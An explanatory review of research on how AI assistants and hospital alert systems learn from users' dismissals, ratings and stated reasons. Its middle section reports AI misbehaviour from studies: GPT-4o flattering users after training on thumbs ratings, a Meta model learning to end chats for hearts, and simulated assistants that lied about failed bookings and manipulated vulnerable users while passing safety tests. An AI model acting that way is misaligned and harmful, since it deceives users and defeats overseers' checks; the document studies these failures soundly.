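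Suppose the assistant underestimates the time lost to an interruption, offers a rewrite in mid-sentence, and the writer dismisses the box. If the developer concludes that the writer rarely wants rewrites and lowers p to 10%, the expected benefit falls to 6 seconds. That is less than the time lost to an interruption at a pause, so the assistant stops offering rewrites altogether. If the writer says "bad moment", the developer can raise the estimate of time lost to mid-sentence interruptions and leave p alone, and the assistant keeps offering rewrites at pauses. Similarly, the developer can lower the estimated benefit if the writer says "already noticed the problem", and raise the estimated time lost if the writer says "covered my text", then reduce that loss by moving the box.

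### Notices that programmers opened or closed

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested unprompted suggestions on programmers doing their normal work. They built ProAIDE, a feature that suggests code improvements in a JetBrains code editor. It displayed a small notice when a developer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), declined an edit the AI had proposed, or gave the AI an ambiguous instruction. The developer could open the suggestion, dismiss the notice or ignore it. Fifteen developers used ProAIDE for five working days and completed the study's surveys.

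The logs contain 229 notices. Developers opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous instruction, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of the notices that followed a declined edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing matters a great deal, because developers who commit a piece of work have finished it and are ready to review it.

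Timing is a plausible explanation, but the three kinds of notice also differed in other ways. After a commit, ProAIDE offered to review finished code. After a declined edit, it offered more AI help to someone who had just turned some down, which one developer compared to advertising. The notice appeared in the upper right corner after a commit and near the cursor in the other two cases. To isolate timing, the researchers would have had to show the same offer in the same place at different moments.

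Developers dismissed these notices before seeing the suggestion, so a dismissal could not be a judgement of its content. Training a reward model for suggestions on these dismissals would mean treating them as judgements of text that nobody had read. Seven JetBrains programmers who tried an early version said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved.

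Opening a notice doesn't show that the suggestion helped. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Developers opened and dismissed notices at steady rates over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, and those most annoyed by the notices may have been the ones who stopped.

Kuo and colleagues also asked ProAIDE's users for reasons. A short survey with a space for comments appeared five minutes after a developer had used the feature, at most once per session. After a failed edit, one developer wanted ProAIDE to open the chat immediately without asking, while others wanted to start it themselves with a keyboard shortcut. But to protect privacy, the researchers kept the usage logs anonymous and separate from the surveys, so they couldn't match any comment to the dismissal it explained.

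### Reading a programmer's pauses

Researchers can learn more about each reaction in a laboratory. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, observed 18 computer science students who thought aloud as they wrote three small programs. Each student used three versions of an assistant built on GPT-4. One version only answered requests. Another also sent messages and edited code unasked. The third did all of this, but also had its own cursor to show where it was working and let students attach conversations to particular lines.

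The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The researchers classed the other 12% as disruptions, meaning that the student looked at the intervention, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Students responded most often when they had just pasted in several lines (73%), written a comment in the code (69%) or run the program (67%). The most common trigger was finishing a block of code. Students ignored about half of those interventions, many of which only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed more help.

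Some signals were ambiguous. The assistant treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign that the student had little on their mind or was stuck, but students said they were often thinking hard during these pauses. It treated comments in the code as possible requests, but one student wrote them as private notes. Others selected code just to focus on it. The interrupted writer's rule "wait until I pause" has the same problem, because a writer who has stopped typing may be ready for a suggestion or working out the next sentence.

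On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated how disrupted they felt at 1.6 with the version that only answered requests, 4.6 with the plain proactive version and 3.8 with the version that showed its cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions could have been due to chance. Many students said the unprompted help made them more efficient, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with any version.

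Pu and colleagues also report that the largest share of disruptions, 33%, happened while students were writing the code they had planned. But that stage also accounted for 38% of all exchanges with the assistant, so by this count it was no more disruptive than average. Debugging looks like a better time to offer help, since it accounted for 26% of the exchanges and only 7% of the disruptions.

### After every move or only after a mistake

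A game helper and a mathematics tutor, both from 2026, used very different rules for interrupting. The game helper, PEARL, supports players of a puzzle game about parallel programming, who draw links to coordinate moving arrows. PEARL sent advice whenever a player drew a new link, with no minimum interval between messages. In Li, Maram and colleagues (2026), *Oops, Not Now*, ten people with training in computer science played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions. At least five of the ten minimised PEARL or gave up on it.

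Four players complained about the interruptions. One said that feedback arrived after every change, even when the player hadn't finished. Li and colleagues found that players who objected to unprompted advice rarely objected to its content, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. Other complaints were about content. Three players found the answers generic or repetitive, and one received advice about a piece no longer on the board. That advice may have been correct when PEARL began to write it, so a delay can make good advice look bad.

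The mathematics tutor intervened far less. Kotalwar and colleagues had 117 adults solve calculus problems on paper and randomly assigned them to one of three tutors. The first saw only what learners typed. The second could also see the paper through a phone camera when learners asked for help. The third also checked the paper between requests and could offer help unasked. It was set to wait, even if the learner paused, unless it saw a clear, consequential mistake or the learner had been stuck on the same step for some time.

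This tutor examined the paper 5,047 times and waited 96% of the time. It sent 167 unprompted messages to 32 of its 40 learners, all but ten of which pointed out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 7, these learners gave average ratings of 5.5 to the statement that the help supported their progress and 2.5 to the statement that it interrupted them. Twelve of the 40 wanted the tutor to take the initiative more often, including 11 who had already received unprompted messages.

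The cost-benefit rule can explain the contrast. A visible mistake makes it likely that help will be useful, whereas a new link in a half-finished solution is little evidence of whether the player needs help. But the tutor's messages may also have been welcome simply because there were so few, about four per learner in 35 minutes. Welcome help isn't necessarily effective, either. Learners improved with all three tutors, but their scores on a final test without help, adjusted for their earlier scores, didn't differ detectably between tutors. The averages were 4.9 out of 9 with the proactive tutor and 4.2 with the one that saw the paper but waited for requests.

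### What people objected to

The complaints in these studies concern timing, content, form and control. In the table, the mathematics column includes comments on all three tutors.

| Subject | Programmers | Game players | Mathematics learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Help arrived while they were thinking or changing tasks | Advice arrived before they had finished a change | Some wanted help sooner, before they asked |
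| Content | A "review" only summarised the changes they had made | Answers were generic or out of date | Explanations stopped short |
| Form | They had to close pop-ups, and couldn't always see what the AI had edited | A new message appeared after every link | Messages had a lot of text but few worked values |
| Control | They wanted to choose when help appeared and what kind it was | Hints felt like hand-holding | They wanted to hear about mistakes but take the next step themselves |

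The last row shows that a single setting for more or less help is too crude, because a learner can want more frequent corrections but less help with the next step. Kotalwar and colleagues recommend separate settings for when to help, what to address and how much of the work to take over. They base this on learners' comments, since their tutor used one fixed combination of the three.

Users can also state some of these preferences before anything has gone wrong. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent a week using an editor in which they created their own AI "partners". They gave each partner a role, chose the events that might prompt it, such as a pause or a finished sentence, and wrote a condition for when it should comment. A partner that looks for evidence might check the text at each pause, but comment only if a claim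 lacks support. Participants found suggestions less intrusive when they were visually light and didn't tell them what to do. They still often ignored suggestions because they wanted to keep writing, not because they thought the suggestions were bad.

### Learning from engagement and dismissal

A product can't rely on people thinking aloud, so developers have to decide what a reaction means. Whenever a student ignored an offer of help during a pause, the assistant that Pu and colleagues tested waited 30 seconds longer before making another. In effect, its designers assumed that an ignored offer had always come too soon.

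In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that adapts to each user. A language model called the Observer receives screenshots and the user's recent mouse and keyboard actions. It describes what the user is doing, infers their immediate goal, and decides whether help would be worth an interruption. If so, a second model prepares the help. Coco then labels the Observer's decision as right if the user engages with the suggestion and wrong if the user rejects it.

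These labels alone could teach the Observer to stay silent. If the user rejects 15 of its 20 suggestions, most of the labels count against making suggestions, so the next version makes fewer and receives fewer labels. An assistant that never interrupts gets no rejections, and nothing in its data shows that the user would have benefited from help.

Coco therefore looks for missed opportunities to help. A model first searches the record of the user's work for signs that they needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. Its instructions require at least three observations as evidence. The model then looks for the earliest moment when Coco stayed silent even though the need was already apparent and help would have been worth an interruption. If the model is at least 75% confident, Coco relabels that moment as one when it should have offered help.

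Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this search finds possible needs rather than confirmed preferences. A writer who retypes a sentence five times may be stuck or may be enjoying getting it right. If Coco wrongly infers that the writer wants help, it will keep offering help in similar situations until the writer has rejected enough offers to correct it.

When a label contradicts the Observer's decision, the model rewrites its description of the situation to fit the label. Coco can learn from the corrected examples in two ways:

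- **Training weights:** Coco-LoRA trains an adapter on the corrected examples.
- **Rewriting the prompt:** Coco-PE leaves the weights alone and edits a list of rules in the Observer's prompt. The model makes decisions with the current rules and compares its mistakes with nearby moments that it judged correctly. It then proposes lessons, and a further step adds, rewrites or deletes rules.

One of the researchers used the second method for a week and inspected the rules. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when the researcher was scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, it had also learned that the researcher welcomed help with writing new material but preferred to insert verified content alone.

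These rules read like reasons, but a model wrote them to explain the user's behaviour. If Coco inferred "no rewrites in grant applications" from the interrupted writer's dismissal, it would stop offering rewrites even at pauses, and could then detect the error only through its search for missed opportunities. Several participants in the user study wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and have more control over it.

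### What Coco's score measures

In the user study, ten people used Coco-PE on their own computers for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines three counts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of suggestions that users gave a thumbs-up. FP is the number that they gave a thumbs-down or dismissed without opening in full. FN is the number of times users asked for help when Coco had stayed silent. For a single user, an F1 of 0.199 means about eight errors for every suggestion with a thumbs-up, and 0.515 means about two.

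The improvement was large and broad. On the first day, six of the ten users received no suggestion that they rated as helpful, but all six later did. However, Shao and colleagues describe no group that used Coco without adaptation, so part of the rise could come from changes in the users. For example, a user who gave 4 thumbs-up, rejected 10 suggestions and asked for help 6 times in a day would produce an F1 of 0.33. If that user stopped asking, F1 would rise to 0.44 although the suggestions were no better. Shao and colleagues note that people may also want help without asking for it, which the score doesn't measure. The score also excludes suggestions that users opened but didn't rate.

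In a larger test with simulated users, Shao and colleagues took recordings of 108 computer tasks and had Kimi-K2.6, a language model, play four kinds of user, from one who likes to delegate repetitive work to one who prefers to learn by doing. For each moment, Kimi-K2.6 decided whether that user would want help. People then checked the moments labelled "yes" and removed those where they found no support for the label. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the Observer, the average F1 was 0.19 before adaptation, 0.46 with Coco-LoRA and 0.48 with Coco-PE. Giving Qwen-3.5-9B the user description that had produced the labels raised the average only to 0.39, so in this test, learning from particular cases worked better than a general statement of preferences.

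F1 doesn't count the moments when an assistant rightly stays silent, so the F1 scores need a baseline. The published counts show that an assistant that offered help at every test moment would score 0.90 with the simulated user who wanted help most often. Its average across all four simulated users would be 0.44, close to Coco's 0.48. Coco's advantage is clearer in accuracy. It judged 78% of the moments correctly, compared with 35% for always offering help.

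The simulation may also have given Coco-PE information that a dismissal lacks. The prompt used to draw lessons from mistakes has a place for the rationale behind each label, and the simulated user wrote one for every decision. When a real user dismisses a suggestion without comment, a model has to supply the explanation. Researchers could use the benchmark to test the value of reasons directly by running the same method with and without the rationales, though the reasons would still come from a model and probably be clearer than most people's.

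### Assistants trained on simulated people

Coco's first-day results show how little an assistant knows about a new user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to give an assistant a better start by training it on simulated people. They had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 personas, whose age, occupation and other details came from US census statistics, and write a week of activities for each. At moments when the assistant might help, the simulated person judged its proposal and explained why. The researchers sorted these explanations into five categories: timing, priorities, how much the assistant should do by itself, style, and fit with the situation.

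They then trained a small language model on about 100,000 examples. One version learned only to produce the preferred response, while the other also learned which categories of reasons mattered in each case. In simulated tests, the first version correctly decided whether to intervene 39% of the time and the second 82%, compared with 14% before training. This suggests that an assistant can learn when to intervene from the categories of reasons, though the second version also had more information to learn from.

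The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, as it had in the training data, a trained assistant made the right timing decision in 88% of cases. This fell to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. Much of what the assistant had learned about good timing was apparently specific to GPT-4.1.

The assistant then adapts to its real user without further training. After a suggestion, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate it from 1 to 5 in each category, and add a comment. For each category k, the program computes a direction in the model's internal activations,

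v_k = average of h(x⁺) − average of h(x⁻)

where h is the activation that a text produces, x⁻ is a response the user rejected or ignored, and x⁺ is the user's comment on what the assistant should have done. When the assistant next responds, the program shifts its activations to

h′ = h + Σ_k α_k v_k

with a strength α_k that grows after negative feedback in that category and fades if no more arrives.

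In this design, the program therefore needs a comment such as "wait until I've finished the sentence" to work out a direction, because the comment supplies x⁺. A rejection without a comment can only add another x⁻ or strengthen an existing direction. Xuan and colleagues didn't test the assistant without the comments, so how much they help is unknown.

The researchers tested the assistant on 34 people, using illustrated stories about everyday situations. Participants preferred the personalised response to an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. In a second part, they reacted to ten successive suggestions from an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated. The adaptive assistant got the highest average ratings for trust and satisfaction, but with only about 11 people per group, the researchers treat this result as descriptive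 rather than as a test. Participants also only read about the interruptions, which is much less annoying than being interrupted.

### A trial of dismissals with and without reasons

None of these studies compared an assistant that learns from dismissals alone with one that also learns why people dismissed its suggestions. Kuo and colleagues collected both dismissals and reasons but couldn't link them, and Xuan and colleagues used the two together.

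A trial with the writing assistant would need three groups of writers, assigned at random:

- **Dismissals only:** The assistant learns from what writers accept and dismiss, and never asks why.
- **Reasons collected but not used:** After a dismissal, the form with causes such as "Bad moment" appears at the next pause, but the assistant ignores the answers.
- **Reasons used:** Writers see the same form, and the assistant also learns from their answers.

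Comparing the last two groups would show how much the assistant learned from the reasons, since both would have the same form. Comparing the first and last would show whether the benefit justifies the trouble of asking. The analysis would keep writers who never fill in the form in their group, because a product would have such users too. The form couldn't promise a particular change in either group, because writers in the second would notice that nothing happened.

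All three assistants would start identical and update in the same way. They would also delay a small random share of rewrites until the next pause. Without this variation, the assistant that learns only from dismissals could never learn that a writer objects to the timing, and the comparison would be unfair to it.

The number of dismissals would be a poor measure of success, because an assistant can reduce it by staying silent. Researchers should instead count how many rewrites per hour writers accept and keep until the end of the session, and measure how long writers take to resume typing after each suggestion. The time writers spend on the form would count against it. Short interviews with a random sample from each group would show whether the assistant missed times when writers wanted help.

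Such a trial would have to be larger than the studies so far. Suppose writers find 40% of suggestions disruptive when the assistant learns from dismissals, and 30% when it also learns from reasons. If reactions to suggestions were independent, the trial would need about 350 suggestions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But reactions from the same writer are correlated. With 20 suggestions per writer and a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need almost five times as many, or about 1,700 suggestions from 85 writers in each group.

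Researchers could run a simpler test first. They would ask every writer for reasons, train one copy of the assistant with the reasons and one without, and check which copy better predicts how the same writers react the following week. This would show whether the reasons contain useful information, but only for the kinds of suggestion that the original assistant made.

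## Reasons and ratings in products and hospitals

Some systems in everyday use collect far more judgements than any of these studies did. Chat companies have trained assistants on ratings from the public, and hospital software has for years prompted clinicians to give reasons for dismissing its alerts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT that it later withdrew for flattering users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

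OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, OpenAI scores each response with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

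An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. A writer asks what the assistant thinks of a grant application. The main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the reward based on thumbs scores the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 lower, so training favours flattery.

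OpenAI says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Because several changes arrived together, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for release measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to pass even if it earns them through flattery.

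The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' remarks were vague and came from a few people, but they were more accurate than the ratings.

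OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that OpenAI would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

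### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users probably just didn't bother to react.

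They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
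| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The larger gain in hearts is well established, but the smaller one could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The model had also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give one when they finish a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

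But these goodbyes account for little of the gain. The rise from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 21,000 goodbyes per million messages. If each was still twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the change in tone, which is harder to call a fault because some users surely prefer a warmer assistant.

Before anyone trained an assistant on the reward model, its average score closely tracked the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it only with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

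### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Before either of these results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training on ratings can produce much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users.

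In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users gave the assistant good ratings when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use, and it learned to do so. When only 2% of users rated this way, it learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

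Real users would be harder to tell apart. The researchers had a model write each user's background and told it to imply that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The later results from OpenAI and Meta involve real people and milder behaviour, and neither company reports that its model singled out vulnerable users.

The simulations still suggest that the harmful behaviour is hard to fix. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce it, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a model judge to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, although the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

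### Whether reasons would have prevented these failures

Asking users for reasons could probably have prevented the unnecessary goodbyes. If people who left a heart had been able to pick "solved my problem" or "friendly tone", Meta could have learned that many of them were pleased with an earlier answer and happened to react to the last message.

Flattery is harder to prevent by asking for reasons. If the assistant calls a weak application outstanding, its writer may sincerely choose "accurate assessment" as the reason for a thumbs-up. Training on that reason will reward flattery as if it were accuracy, which could be worse than training on the thumbs-up alone. Frik and colleagues found that products also prompt users for less explanation after positive ratings, where flattery would show up.

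Reasons from people who dislike flattery are more useful. Suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-ups from 70% to 75%, while one rater in twenty writes something like "stop telling me everything is brilliant". An A/B test based on ratings would favour the update, but somebody who read the comments would find the complaint and could have experts test for flattery before the release.

Asking for feedback soon afterwards works well for interruptions, but a writer can judge advice on a grant application better after the funder has replied. Asking the writer then might reveal that advice they first liked was flattery. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction also addresses this delay between getting advice and learning whether it was good.

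Users' explanations could not have revealed the false bookings in the simulation, because a user who believes the assistant might write "booked my flight quickly". The developer would have to compare that comment with the record of the failed booking to find the error. Reading a sample of comments wouldn't reliably expose manipulation of a small group either. If the assistant manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 50 comments has a 36% chance of including none from those users, and any it does include may be full of praise.

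It therefore matters whether a written comment trains the model directly or first goes to a person who investigates it. Frik and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as saying that user feedback helps them improve and monitor their products, which could involve either route. The eBay prototype is mainly for people, since it aims to give product teams detailed data on performance and possible problems. Regulation may also encourage such monitoring. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on those systems throughout their lifetime, and the researchers suggest that feedback forms could help providers comply.

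### Comments that revealed broken alerts

Hospitals have more experience with having people investigate reasons. Their software checks patients' records against rules written by staff and shows an alert when a rule applies, for example when a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Clinicians can usually dismiss, or override, the alert. An *override reason* is the explanation they give, either chosen from a menu or written in their own words.

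Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, kept clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts for audits, but nobody used them to improve the alerts. Then a student noticed by chance that some of the comments were furious. This led Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, to examine all 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each rule, one reviewer read up to 50 comments and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then assessed the findings.

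They classified a rule as broken if at least one of its alerts contradicted the rule's stated logic. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, and another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the patient's record. These 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules that had shown an alert in that period, including those with too few comments to examine.

The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients who were supposedly not taking any. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software listed it in a separate class of "alpha/beta blockers" that the rule didn't check. Someone who knew only that clinicians kept overriding this alert might have concluded that they disagreed with the medical advice.

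Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways to decide which rules to investigate first. The simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that received a comment. The second ranked them by the share of comments containing signs of frustration, which were identified using a list of words and punctuation. The third used a classifier trained on comments that a researcher had labelled as worth investigating or not. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Faulty rules here include the 13 that could be improved.

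| Ranking | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance of ranking a faulty rule higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 50% |
| How often clinicians commented | 8 | 49% |
| Signs of frustration | 16 | 72% |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 74% |

The content of the comments was therefore far more informative than how often people commented. This may be because clinicians also comment on alerts that work, for example to record that a patient has declined a vaccine. The results may overstate how well the word list works, because the researchers refined it on the same collection of comments. The reviewers had also used comments to find the faults, so a broken rule that nobody complained about would count as sound.

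The hospital group decided that it needed neither ranking method to choose which comments to read. The 120 rules had received 36,369 comments in 660 days, or about 55 a day, averaging 25 characters each, which is less than a page of text a day. Staff who maintain the alerts now get all the previous day's comments in an email, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

### When the reasons are empty

Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Doctors had to choose from a menu whenever they overrode an alert, and could then type an explanation. In 38% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected". In another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that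 the doctor overrode the alert.

They typed something for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand therefore had an intelligible comment, and some of these comments merely said that a doctor had made the decision. The number of alerts may explain much of this, since inpatient doctors saw 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered and would have had little time to explain each override.

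Even so, there were about 4,300 intelligible comments in 31 months, or roughly 140 a month, few enough for one person to read. According to one comment, a patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so had received all the prescriptions that day. A comment like this could help staff refine the rule for duplicate prescriptions, which produced 80% of the alerts.

A menu can also lack the option people need. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, mostly with reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will review chart".

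The menu had no option for bad timing, so that complaint appeared only in the 98 typed comments. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early", and another demanded the removal of an alert "that stops me from starting a visit". The interrupted writer had the same complaint. Some of the 188 who chose "will review chart" may have shared it, since a doctor who has just opened a chart has had no time to read it. Doctors could also click "remind me next visit" without giving a reason, and did so 182 times. The researchers suspect that some used this option to avoid the question.

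Clinicians may also write comments for someone who will never read them. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some override reasons left the decision to another person, although other users often can't see these reasons.

### Overrides of useful alerts

A developer who trained an alert system to avoid overrides by doctors would remove some alerts that patients need. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides in Saudi Arabia and judged 79% of them appropriate. But the doctors' overrides were least reliable for alerts about new drug allergies, where a mistake could cause a severe allergic reaction. The pharmacists judged 21 of those 37 overrides inappropriate.

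Doctors overrode the blood pressure alert 60% of the time, but in its randomised trial, those who saw it placed orders in line with its advice in 50% of cases, compared with 35% among those who never saw it. Their patients' blood pressure also improved more. Many doctors had apparently dismissed the alert and then acted on it later in the visit. Similarly, a writer might close an assistant's suggestion and then fix the sentence by hand, and you couldn't tell from the dismissal that the suggestion had helped.

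Reasons can partly correct this impression. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" suggests that the doctor took the alert seriously, which an override alone does not. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises hospitals to monitor why staff override alerts and what happens to patients afterwards, instead of relying on the override rate.

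### What hospitals repaired

Comments have led to repairs, but there is much less evidence about what the repairs achieved. Aaron and colleagues describe an alert for patients taking the heart drug digoxin, meant to appear when their potassium was low or nobody had measured it for 90 days. It also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After staff changed the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. But the researchers report that the new rule required a numerical result below 3.0. If so, it also stopped alerting doctors to patients with no recent test, and some of the lost alerts would have been useful.

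Another alert reminded clinicians to check the blood level of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Several pointed out that their patients were using it only as eye drops, which don't require the test. Staff excluded eye drops from the alert, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly. The fix was still correct, and it may have affected few patients.

Three studies from 2025 give a similarly incomplete picture. Samal and colleagues collected the complaints about timing but didn't test a fix. Moving the alert would not have been easy, because opening the chart was the only step all the doctors shared that still left time to prescribe.

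Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two kinds of prescription alert, which stopped about 13,000 interruptions a month. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) connects this decision to a survey in which 81% of physicians said there were too many alerts and 55% admitted sometimes dismissing them without looking at the content. The dates are puzzling, because the analysis places the removal in January 2022, the month before the survey. The hospital kept the most unpopular alert and removed the second and third most unpopular, which staff considered unimportant for safety.

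Prescriptions of "powerful drugs" didn't rise after the alert about them was removed. The other removed alert had warned that prescribing seven or more drugs at once would reduce the hospital's payment. Such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after its removal, so it had probably had some effect. The researchers saw no harm to patients, but they didn't measure whether physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the purpose of removing these two.

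In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection, and its overrides had risen sharply in April 2023. The dashboards showed the rise but not the cause, and technical staff found no error in the rule. Interviews suggested several causes. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and nurses at the site with the most overrides thought that checking isolation was not their job. The alert had originally been for infection-control staff. The researchers recommended showing it only to infection-control staff, in a form that didn't interrupt their work, but did not report an override rate after the change.

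None of the three studies therefore shows that acting on reasons reduced the override rate. The clearest reduction in alerts came from a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in which clinicians and specialists reviewed alerts by hand in ten steps. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that this review reduced unnecessary alerts by 15% and describes it as separate from the use of override comments.

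Small usability tests suggest that it helps to ask for feedback again after each revision. In *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), researchers revised an alert about throat infections over four rounds with 12 participants in total. They added explanations after the first group found the alert unclear, then shortened it after the second group found it too wordy. The share of participants who completed every task rose from 67% in the first round to 100% in the last, and average satisfaction rose from 2.3 to 4.0. With about three people per round, some of this improvement could be due to chance.

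People who agree that an alert is unhelpful may want different remedies. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), 67 trainee doctors who had found a hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful suggested improvements. Forty per cent wanted an alert that didn't interrupt them, 34% wanted a way to indicate that the patient was already being treated, and 31% wanted the tools removed. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) asked for alerts in batches, or in the afternoon when they write their notes.

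### From fixed rules to trained assistants

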